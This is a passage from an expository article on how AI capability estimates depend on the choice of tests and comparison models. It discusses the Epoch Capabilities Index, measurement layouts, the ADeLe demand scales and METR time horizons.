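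Suppose a group of older systems gets half of all coding questions and half of all vision questions right, so researchers give both kinds a difficulty of 0. System C has taken only the coding questions and System D only the vision questions. Each gets 73% right, so each has an estimated ability of 1. The researchers then add an equally large group of newer systems that get 88% of the coding questions right but still only 50% of the vision questions. In the combined data, the vision questions appear about 0.8 units harder than the coding questions, so D's estimated ability is now about 0.8 higher than C's, even though neither system has been retested.

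### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that faces this problem on a large scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number for its general capability, even if two models have never taken the same benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, which uses the formula

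$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ corresponds to discrimination. This is the IRT formula with a whole benchmark instead of an item and a percentage instead of a right or wrong answer.

The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so models tested on only one of them can also be compared. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. To fix the scale, they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

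Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. Because each definition depends on the other, the program solves for both at once, much as one can solve two equations with two unknowns. A model's capability score therefore also depends on other models' results.

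Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 points on the scale and GPT-5 is at 150. The slopes of the benchmarks differ a lot. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but as a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

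Ho and colleagues admit that no single number can fully describe a model. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. To show how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates capability from maths or software benchmarks alone. A model with 155 points overall might have 160 in maths, meaning that it does as well in maths as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

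Because the index uses whole benchmarks, it also lacks a kind of invariance that item-level IRT has. Ho and colleagues note that if someone split a benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the fit would in effect count it twice. The models' estimated capabilities could then change even though they had answered the same questions in the same way.

### How far the published values move

Ho and colleagues' results include a fairly clean test of population dependence. Their main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. When they added about 100 earlier results, GPT-5's capability went from 2.65 to 2.61 on their original scale and GPT-4's from 1.60 to 1.62. The gap between the two shrank by about 6%, even though the added results were for older models. The estimated yearly gain dropped from 0.55 to 0.42, but the new trend also covered a longer period. Leaving out benchmarks usually had a smaller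 effect on the trend. Over 100 refits, each leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks, the yearly gain was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64, with a median of 0.54.

Epoch AI keeps adding models and benchmarks. Its *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41, up from 38 in the paper, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly tracked benchmarks also feed into the index. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data haven't changed.

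Most models scored in more than one edition of the index have shifted only slightly. OpenAI's o1 had 142.3 points in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 142.7 in Epoch's September 2026 edition, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. GPT-4 seems to have shifted more, from 125.8 points in the earlier edition to 122 in a more recent figure from Globaia, a website that charts the index. The Globaia figure is second-hand, but if it is right, the shift equals about three months of progress at the frontier, which Epoch estimates at 14 points a year since September 2024.

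It's hard to say what caused any one of these shifts. Epoch may have added scores for that model, results for other models, or new benchmarks, and it has also changed its statistical method. The scores of the two anchor models are fixed. If new data made GPT-5 look weaker relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 would still have 150 points, and the scores of all the other models would change instead.

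Two indices built with the same method may not be comparable. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, with roughly 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Too few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so a score on Anthropic's version can't substitute for a score on Epoch's.

Shifts of a point or less hardly matter when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, which are more than 20 points apart, but they can matter at the top of the ranking. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. That spring, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) had given GPT-5.5 Pro 159 points, with a 90% interval from about 155 to 161. Claude Fable 5's lead was no larger than the change in GPT-5.5 Pro's score over a few weeks.

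## How can one system's capabilities be inferred from what each task demands?

The Epoch index places a model on its scale by comparing it with other models. A tester can avoid such comparisons by examining each item to determine what it demands, then finding the level of demand at which a given system starts to fail. Burden's "size" capability for mazes is the simplest case.

The inference is harder when items require several capabilities at once, as most do. Burden and colleagues describe a task in a simulated 3D arena where a reward disappears behind one of three walls. To reach it, an agent must understand that the reward still exists when out of sight (*object permanence*), remember which wall it is behind, and find its way there over ramps. A single failure doesn't show which of these the agent lacks. But if the agent succeeds on other tasks with equally difficult routes, and on others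 that require as much memory, it probably lacks object permanence. Burden and colleagues call this *triangulation*.

### From an average to a grid

Burnell, Burden and colleagues developed an earlier, simpler version of the idea in *Not a Number* (2022). Adding easy trials raises an agent's average score without making the agent more capable, so they describe each trial by its features instead of relying on the average.

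*Relevant* features should make a task harder, as fog does for a self-driving car. *Irrelevant* features, such as the colour of an obstacle, should make no difference, so testers can vary them to check how robust a system is. Which features are relevant depends on the task, since a car can ignore the colour of a parked van but not the colour of a traffic light.

Burnell and colleagues tried this on the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 contest with tasks inspired by research on animal cognition. They plotted each agent's success rates on a grid by reward size and distance. An agent called Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, so a user could predict where it would fail. The failures of another agent, Sparklemotion, followed no clear pattern.

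To get a single figure for capability, they average the success rates of all grid cells that contain at least one trial. Each cell counts equally, whether it has ten trials or 1,000. If we treat simple and double negation as two cells, System A gets 63% by this method, whatever the mix of items. But like a worst-case score, the figure depends on which kinds of item the test covers.

### Measurement layouts

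Burden and colleagues replaced the grid with a statistical model they call a *measurement layout*, which specifies how a system's capabilities and a task's demands combine to produce success. The model describes the task by its features and the system by a *cognitive profile*, which contains the system's capabilities, biases and level of noise. Formulas called *linking functions* connect the two.

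Their layout for the Animal-AI Olympics has two capabilities, navigation and vision. The chance that an agent copes with the navigation in a task is

$$P_{\text{nav}} = \sigma\big(N - d\,(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}r) + b\,x\big)$$

where $N$ is the agent's navigation ability and $d$ is the distance to the reward. The number $r$ is 0 if the reward is in front of the agent, ½ if it is to the side and 1 if it is behind, so a reward behind the agent counts as half as far away again. As before, $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with ½ at zero.

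The last term accounts for the agent's bias towards one side. $b$ is positive if the agent tends to go right, and $x$ is 1 for a reward on the right, −1 for one on the left and 0 for one in the centre. The bias therefore helps when the reward is on the side the agent favours and hurts when it is on the other side.

For vision, the formula is $P_{\text{vis}} = \sigma(V - s)$, where $V$ is the agent's visual ability and $s$ goes up as the reward gets smaller. The layout multiplies the two chances:

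$$P = P_{\text{nav}} \times P_{\text{vis}}$$

Suppose an agent has a navigation ability of 2.5 and no bias, and the reward is 2 units in front of it. Then $P_{\text{nav}}$ is σ(0.5), or 62%. If $P_{\text{vis}}$ is 80%, the agent's overall chance of success is 50%. If the reward is 2 units behind it, $P_{\text{nav}}$ drops to 38% and the overall chance to 30%.

Multiplying is appropriate here because neither skill can replace the other. An agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from being good at navigation, and the product is never higher than the lower of the two chances. Other skills can make up for one another. In an example from the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, we can recognise a person by voice if the picture is too blurry. For skills like these, Burden and colleagues would add the contributions instead. Whoever builds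 the layout has to choose between adding and multiplying, and the wrong choice will distort the estimates of both skills.

Some results don't fit any combination of abilities and biases, so the layout also includes noise:

$$P_{\text{final}} = (1 - n)\,P + n\,c$$

Here $n$ is the noise level, between 0 and 1, and $c$ is a constant that Burden and colleagues calculate from the agent's average score. If $n$ is 0.3, the demands of the task determine 70% of the prediction and the constant determines the rest. But the average score depends on the mix of tasks, so the estimated profile of a noisy agent could shift somewhat when the mix changes, even though the mix appears nowhere else in the model.

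These formulas predict results from a known profile. Burden and colleagues also use them to infer an unknown profile from an agent's results. They first treat every ability level in the range of the tasks as equally likely. A program then draws 2,000 possible profiles, favouring those that make the agent's results more probable. The average of the draws is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

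The estimated abilities have the same units as the demands. If the tester measures distance in metres, a navigation ability of 20 means the agent has a 50% chance of coping with a distance of 20 metres when the reward is straight ahead and the agent has no bias.

### The Animal-AI contestants

Burden and colleagues applied this layout to 68 agents from the contest, using 69 tasks that required only simple goal-directed behaviour. They knew nothing about how the agents worked. The tasks set the range for navigation abilities at 0 to 5.3 and for visual abilities at 0 to 1.9.

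Agents with similar scores sometimes had quite different ability profiles. One agent, Cocel, passed 36% of the tasks, with an estimated navigation ability of 0.25 and visual ability of 1.07. Another passed 39%, with estimates of 1.65 for navigation and 0.31 for vision. Cocel mainly needs to improve at navigation and the other agent at vision, which can't be inferred from their average scores.

But 69 results are not many for estimating four quantities. The standard deviations for the second agent were 0.90 for navigation and 0.27 for vision, and Cocel's visual ability was uncertain by 0.51. The differences between the two agents are therefore less than twice their combined uncertainty. Two other agents, Thursday and MadStorks, had similar scores (30% and 28%). Burden and colleagues explain that Thursday is better at navigation but has a strong bias to the right. Thursday's estimated navigation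 ability is higher (0.71 against 0.39), but the uncertainties are 0.50 and 0.33, so this difference is also less than twice the combined uncertainty.

To test the layout's predictions, the researchers set aside a random fifth of the tasks, estimated each agent's profile from the rest, and predicted its results on that fifth. They did this 15 times. They graded the predictions with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If the prediction is 80%, the squared difference is 0.04 when the agent succeeds and 0.64 when it fails.

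For comparison, they used each agent's average success rate as the prediction for every task. The layout predicted results better than this for agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks. Its advantage was smaller for agents that passed or failed nearly everything, because their results varied little.

The formula for vision may also have contributed. Since visual ability can't exceed 1.9, $P_{\text{vis}}$ can't exceed σ(1.9), or 87%, even for the largest reward. Several agents passed 99% of the tasks. Unless the program rescales the numbers, for example with a linking function, the layout will underestimate those agents however good the data are.

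### Thirty invented agents

Nobody knows the true abilities of the contestants, so the first study couldn't show whether the profiles were right. For a second study, Burden and colleagues split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents by writing rules for when each would succeed, then used them to generate results on 2,188 tasks from a test of object permanence. Team B built a layout and tried to work out what the agents were like without seeing the rules.

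The seven capabilities in this layout were object permanence, memory, vision, and the ability to handle flat ground, ramps, platforms and lava. The layout also included a left-right bias and a noise level. Some of the agents had object permanence and one weakness. For example, one agent passed 95% of tasks without lava but only 10% of those with it. Team B estimated its ability to handle lava at 0.08, very close to that 10% pass rate.

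Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It missed both "fraudsters", which had no object permanence and went to the place where they had last seen the reward. This trick works on all the tasks except some based on an experiment with day-old chicks. In those, the reward rolls away, the lights go out, and the reward ends up behind a screen, so the agent has to infer where it went.

Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks (1.6%) tested object permanence in this way. One fraudster passed 99% of all tasks and the other 94%, and Team B concluded that both had object permanence. Burden and colleagues say that a tester would have to give the chick tasks more weight to catch the fraudsters. So a layout, like an average score, can give the wrong answer when the most informative tasks are rare.

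Team B also measured the errors in its estimates, on a scale where each ability runs from 0 to 1. For object permanence, the typical error was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 across the 13 agents whose rules used only features that the layout included. For those 13 agents, the error for vision was higher (0.24, compared with 0.16 for all agents) and the error for memory was about the same. Team B didn't reanalyse the other 17 agents with a more complete layout, so we don't know how much of the difference in object permanence came from the missing features.

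This inference can go wrong, as it did for one of those 17 agents. The agent passed the basic navigation tasks and every task in which the reward was under one of three cups, but failed the other kinds of object-permanence task. Team B's layout didn't include task type as a feature, and the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so Team B concluded that the agent had poor object permanence and trouble with platforms.

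The layout nevertheless predicted this agent's results on unseen tasks almost perfectly. Its Brier score was 0.012, while predictions from the average success rate scored 0.250, the same as always answering "50%". The wrong explanation didn't reduce accuracy because the unseen tasks came from the same collection, where the presence of platforms was correlated with the kind of task. On a new cup task with platforms, the layout would probably predict failure and the agent would succeed. Accurate predictions on the original mix of tasks are therefore weak evidence that a profile is correct.

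The layout predicted results better than the average did for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. Those five included the two fraudsters and an agent that passed every task. Burden and colleagues didn't test what happens when a tester removes the easy tasks, but they expect the layout's predictions to stay about as good and predictions from the average to get much worse.

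### Eighteen scales for language models

Building a measurement layout requires someone who knows the domain well, and a scale such as distance to a reward is useless for questions about law or chemistry. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026) introduces the 18 scales of the ADeLe method, which are meant for any task in text.

Eleven scales cover cognitive capabilities such as logical reasoning, attention, and understanding what other people think, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two cover features that make an item harder without requiring more skill or knowledge. *Atypicality* is how unusual an item is, which matters because a model may have memorised the answers to common ones. *Volume* is how much work an item contains. If a question consists of ten simple additions and all must be right, a system that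 gets each one right 98% of the time will pass only 82% of the time, although the question requires no more skill at arithmetic than a single addition. A separate rating covers how hard it is to guess the answer.

Each scale goes from 0, for no demand, to "5+". In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. An item like this may demand level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

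The researchers wanted each level to mean roughly the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ should be able to answer an item at level $l$, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The scales therefore refer to a population of people, which doesn't change when new AI models are released. The researchers haven't yet tested large groups of people to check whether the levels match these proportions.

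The researchers had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, for a total of nearly 290,000 ratings. For each scale, GPT-4o received a description of every level with three example items. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. They met to discuss the largest disagreements and settled the rest by majority vote.

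The researchers measured agreement with an index called $r_{WG}$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random ratings. Values above 0.7 are usually considered good. The index ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 between GPT-4o and the human consensus, averaging 0.86. The human raters agreed with one another slightly less before their meeting, averaging 0.83.

These numbers show that GPT-4o's ratings are usually close to the consensus, but not that they are usually the same. By the standard formula for the index, two raters who always differed by exactly one level on a six-level scale would still score about 0.83. A constant error would do little harm. If GPT-4o rated every item one level too high, a model's measured ability would also be about one level too high, so it could still be compared with the demands of new items. Errors that vary between kinds of items are worse, because they change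 which items seem hard.

### From ratings to abilities

To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, we could measure how its success rate falls as the demand for that knowledge rises. But if an item requires level 2 in science and level 5 in logical reasoning, a failure probably has nothing to do with science. Items that require only science would avoid this problem, but hardly any exist. We can't test every combination of demands either, because 19 ratings with six levels each allow about 600 trillion combinations.

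The researchers therefore exclude items that depend more on something other than the capability being measured. When they calculate the success rate at level 3 of science knowledge, they leave out every item rated above 3 on any other scale. This rule left 3,785 of the 16,108 items for science. An excluded item may still be useful for the scale on which it is rated highest.

The filter doesn't exclude items with other demands at the *same* level. Suppose a model has enough knowledge for 80% of the items at level 3 of science, but these items also require level 3 reasoning, which it manages half the time. It will pass about 40% of them, and its estimated science ability will be too low. The same model would get a higher estimate from items that demanded less of other abilities. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the results depend on how the demands are correlated in the collection.

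The researchers use the remaining items to calculate the model's success rate at each level from 1 to 5, then fit an S-shaped *characteristic curve* to these five points. As in item response theory, the model's ability is roughly the level where the curve crosses 50%.

More precisely, the ability is the *area* under the curve, starting from level 0. If the curve has steepness $a$ and crosses 50% at level $b$, the area is

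$$\text{ability} = \frac{1}{a} \ln\left(1 + e^{ab}\right)$$

For $a = 1$ and $b = 4.3$, this gives 4.31, so the area and the crossing point are nearly equal. They differ for weak models, which get many items wrong even when the demands are low. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the curve starts at 62% and the area is 1.95, almost one level above the crossing point. The researchers use the area partly because it can't be negative.

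Very strong models pose a different problem, because the collection has few good items above level 5. The researchers add an artificial point with 0% success at level 20, and give it half of the total weight, so that the curve eventually comes down. Suppose a model gets 80% at every level from 1 to 5. Its results don't show where it starts to fail, so the artificial point largely determines its estimated ability, and any estimate well above 5 is an extrapolation.

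By comparing a model's 18 ability scores with each item's 18 demand ratings, the researchers can explain why a model scores very differently on tests that are all supposed to measure reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. Its ability level was 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires only level 2 quantitative reasoning and level 1 logical reasoning, while hard OlymMATH questions require about level 4 and sometimes level 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH but much more knowledge of science, which is why the model does slightly worse on it.

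An ADeLe profile, like a measurement layout, uses only one system's results. The ADeLe predictions described earlier come from a separate program trained on the ratings and the model's past results. That program doesn't use the 18 abilities, so its accuracy is better evidence for the ratings than for the ability profiles.

### Repeating the hardest items 500 times

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* illustrates the difference between performance and ability with Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta. On the 3,785 items for science knowledge, 699 of them at level 5, the model scored 62% and had an ability of 4.3. If a tester repeated each level-5 item 500 times in the test, the score would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

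After the repetition, level-5 items make up more than 99% of the test, so the new score is almost the same as the success rate at level 5. Copying the level-5 questions doesn't change the share of them that the model gets right. The success rates at the other levels don't change either, so the five points on the graph stay where they were.

The curve could still move if levels with more items had more influence on the fit. To prevent this, the researchers give the same weight to every level with at least 100 items. Levels with fewer items get less weight because their success rates are less certain. If a tester repeated the items at one of these levels, its weight would rise and the curve might move a little.

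Equal weights matter because real results rarely follow the chosen curve exactly. Consider an invented system that gets 80% of level-2 items and 40% of level-5 items right. A tester fits the Rasch model, in which the curve always has the same steepness. According to this model, 80% at level 2 implies an ability of 3.4, but 40% at level 5 implies 4.6. The system's success falls more slowly than the model allows, so the tester has to compromise, and the compromise depends on the weights:

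| Share of level-5 items | Score | Ability, fitted to all items | Ability, with equal weight for each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 60% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 44% | 4.5 | 4.2 |

When the tester fits the curve to all items, the estimate shifts by a whole level even though the system is the same. If the curve had the right shape, the estimate would not shift, because the results at every level would imply the same ability. The ADeLe curve is more flexible because its steepness can vary, but with only two adjustable numbers it usually can't pass through all five points and the artificial one at level 20. Giving each level equal weight keeps the estimate from depending on the mix of levels, but the curve may still have the wrong shape.

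Repeating old items is also a much milder change than adding new ones. If a tester wrote 699 new science questions at level 5, Llama's success rate on them could differ from its rate on the old ones, because questions with the same rating vary in difficulty and may make different demands on other abilities. The researchers are inconsistent about how much they claim. In the Methods section, they call ability "invariant to the task distribution", but in the caption to the ability profiles they say only that the values are "more robust" to changes in the difficulty of the benchmarks.

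## Do capability estimates hold when the test is changed?

Copying the hardest science questions 500 times left Llama's estimated ability at 4.3, but the copies contained no new results. Testing whether an estimate is stable requires different items. One check, *agreement*, compares estimates of a system's capability from two sets of items. The other, *prediction*, uses what was learned from one set to forecast which items in the other set the system will get right.

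An estimate of ability can stay the same when the test changes and still predict results poorly. If someone measured a language model's ability by its number of parameters, the figure would be the same for every test but would be little help in predicting which questions the model would miss. A program may also predict a model's results well without estimating any ability.

Agreement between estimates means little if they are imprecise. Suppose a system's estimated ability is 1.0 on one half of a test and 1.6 on the other, each with a standard error of 0.5. The estimates agree within their margins of error, but they probably would have even if the system's true ability differed by half a unit between the two halves.

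### Predicting results on new items, tasks and benchmarks

The ADeLe paper tests a program that learns from demand ratings and a model's past results to predict how the model will do on new items. In three increasingly strict tests, the new items come from tasks the program has already seen, from tasks withheld from its training, and from whole benchmarks withheld from its training.

They graded the predictions in two ways. The *ranking score* (AUROC), also used for the earlier ADeLe figures, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for ranking every success above every failure. *Calibration* is whether the predicted chances match what happens. For example, a model should get about 70% of items right when the predicted chance for each is 70%. A calibration error of 0.01 means the predictions are off by about one percentage point on average.

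Calibration and ranking both need to be measured. GPT-4o got 71.3% of all the items right, so predicting a 71.3% chance of success for every item would be well calibrated on this collection but would have a ranking score of only 0.5.

The researchers compared their program with two others that used the text of the questions instead of the demand ratings. One represented each question by an average of numerical codes for its words. The other was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, further trained on the questions and results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives the following averages, which give more weight to stronger models. Each cell shows the ranking score, with the calibration error in brackets.

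| What the program used | New items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Codes for the words | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Full text, read by Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On new items, the trained Llama ranked successes above failures as well as the program with the demand ratings did. That program did better than Llama only when the test changed more. On new benchmarks, the word-based program did slightly worse than guessing. For GPT-4o it scored 0.398, where guessing would score 0.5, so the patterns it had learned were mostly misleading.

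The demand ratings also became less useful, especially for reasoning models. The ranking score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on new items to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. The researchers suspect that their 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands and contain too few items that are hard for the best models. They hypothesize that better coverage would fix much of the problem.

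These results don't show that ability levels are stable, because the program never calculates an ability level. It is a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. Each tree groups items with similar ratings, such as low demands for reasoning and high demands for science knowledge, and predicts the model's success rate in each group. This is closer to a detailed breakdown by kind of item than to a measurement of capability. The results show that success rates for particular combinations of demands carry over fairly well, which even someone who reports only performance could accept.

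Some of the accuracy may not come from demands on capabilities. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that, with only the ratings for atypicality, volume and how hard an item is to guess, the program scored 0.742 on new items, 0.701 on new tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. With all the ratings except these three, it scored 0.827, 0.798 and 0.731. The two groups of ratings evidently contain much of the same information, so it's hard to say how much of the accuracy is due to each.

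Earlier work also found evidence that capability tests can help predict results on unfamiliar data. In 2022, Yang and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, a small language model, to judge reviews of home and kitchen products. The copies were about equally accurate on those reviews, but their accuracy varied on reviews from ten other domains, such as films. For each domain, the researchers tried to explain this variation using either the copies' accuracy on the original reviews alone or that accuracy plus their results on eight slices of the data, including the negation slice.

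Adding the slices significantly improved the fit in five of the ten domains, while adding random slices did not improve it similarly. The slices also tended to help more in domains less like the original one. But the slices measured performance on particular kinds of review, and the researchers assessed the fit on the same 100 copies they had used to find it. The study is therefore better evidence for breaking scores down than for latent capabilities.

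### Predictions from the ability levels alone

The ADeLe supplement also describes a predictor that does use the ability levels and needs no training. For each of the 18 scales, it subtracts the item's demand from the model's ability and turns the difference into a chance of success between 0 and 1. It then combines these 18 chances, and a nineteenth number for how easy the item is to guess, into a single prediction:

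$$S = \left(\frac{1}{19}\sum_{i=1}^{19} p_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

The $p_i$ are the 19 numbers, and $r$ sets how they are averaged. If $r$ is 1, the result is the ordinary average, while a smaller $r$ gives the lowest numbers more weight. Of the three settings tried, $r = 0.25$ ranked items best, with a score of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106. The trained program scored 0.839 on new items, with a calibration error of 0.011. The supplement gives no separate results for withheld tasks or benchmarks, so this predictor hasn't been shown to pass the stricter checks applied to the trained program.

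The poor calibration may be due to the formula rather than the ability levels. Suppose a model is three levels above the demand of a four-option question on 17 scales and three levels below it on the 18th. The model has a 95% chance of meeting each of the first 17 demands but only a 5% chance of meeting the last. It will probably fail unless it guesses right, yet the formula predicts an 80% chance of success.

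Multiplying the 18 chances, as a measurement layout might, would give about 2% for this item. But it would give only 42% for an item on which the model is three levels above *every* demand. So a poor rule for combining the ability levels could make the predictions wrong even if the levels were exactly right.

The researchers also have some evidence that estimates from different sets of items agree. They made a shorter version of their collection, ADeLe-Light, by removing most of the items whose demands closely resembled those of others. The 15 models' ability profiles were nearly the same with the remaining 6,179 items as with all 16,108. This suggests that redundant items have little effect on the profiles, but every item in the short version is also in the long one. Estimating the profiles from ten of the benchmarks and again from the other ten would be a stricter test.

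### Time horizons on two versions of a test

The research organisation METR publishes a figure called a *time horizon* for many new AI models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that a model can complete on its own half the time. A task's length is how long human professionals take to do it. The statistical model is a form of item response theory with human time as the measure of difficulty:

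$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original data, $\beta$ averaged roughly 0.6. At that value, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes has a 65% chance of completing a 50-minute task and a 35% chance for a 200-minute one. Because the measure of task difficulty comes from people, adding other AI models to the analysis doesn't change a model's horizon.

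Changing the tasks can. On METR's first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 320 minutes on a revised set, which is only 11% more. The same page lists old and new horizons for six other models:

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | Revised tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
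| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The seven models stayed in the same order, but the ratios between their horizons changed. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times that of the first GPT-4 version on the old tasks and 59 times on the revised ones. If the revision had made all tasks look easier or harder by the same factor, this ratio would not have changed.

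This is a fairly weak check of agreement, because the two task sets overlap and the margins of error were wide. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, edited 53 and added 73, so 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set were also in the old one in some form. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so any new estimate between about two and 21 hours would have been consistent with it.

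When METR revised the tasks, it also changed the software that runs them. With the new software and the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 270 minutes, so revising the tasks alone seems to have raised it by 19%. METR attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs. But GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software on the same tasks, which suggests that background conditions affected their scores.

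Changing the tasks also affected METR's estimate of progress. The horizons of leading models had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on the old tasks, and every 89 days on the revised ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes what it is estimating. In this sense, a horizon depends on the distribution of tasks, much as performance does.

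### Is there one horizon per model?

A horizon also depends on the success rate the tester chooses. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, the model's 80% horizon on the old tasks was only 27 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 50%, Claude's horizon was much longer, at 289 minutes compared with 173, because its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The five-minute difference at 80% could easily be noise, but the example shows that one horizon may not be enough to describe a model's performance, even on similar tasks.

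METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitted curve is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks. If a strong model fails a few of them, the curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Using other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The estimates also depend on which kinds of task happen to be common at each length, often changing by a factor of two in either direction.

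One group of tasks can greatly change a model's estimate. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out makes little difference to most models' horizons, but it reduces Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, because that model did very well on a public set of research tasks called RE-Bench. Small samples also make the estimates less certain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons rose during 2025.

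The differences between domains are much larger. In 2025, METR applied its method to existing benchmarks and found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for science questions, competition maths and programming. On benchmarks where a model has to operate a computer through its screen or use web pages, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. These figures are rough, because METR estimated many of the human times and had only total scores for some benchmarks. But errors of a factor of two or three wouldn't explain a gap this large.

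When we combine domains, a model's single horizon can mostly reflect the mix of tasks. Suppose a model's horizon is 100 minutes for programming and 2 minutes for operating a computer, with $\beta = 0.6$ for both. If 90% of the tasks at every length are programming, the model succeeds half the time at a length of 79 minutes. That length drops to 14 minutes if half the tasks are programming and to 2.5 minutes if only 10% are, even though the model is the same.

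So a time horizon is more informative when we state the domain it was measured in. METR's figures mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. We can't assume that Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon holds for other kinds of work.

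In some domains, a horizon doesn't make sense. A question about a long video may concern only a few moments in it, and METR found only a weak relationship between a video's length and the difficulty of questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suggests reporting the percentage of correct answers instead in such cases.

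### What a limited number of tests can guarantee

METR and the ADeLe researchers use results on some tasks to draw conclusions about others. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves when such conclusions can come with a guarantee. The paper defines a capability as any summary of a system's results across a whole family of tasks. The summary can be average performance or something stricter, such as whether the system never makes a mistake.

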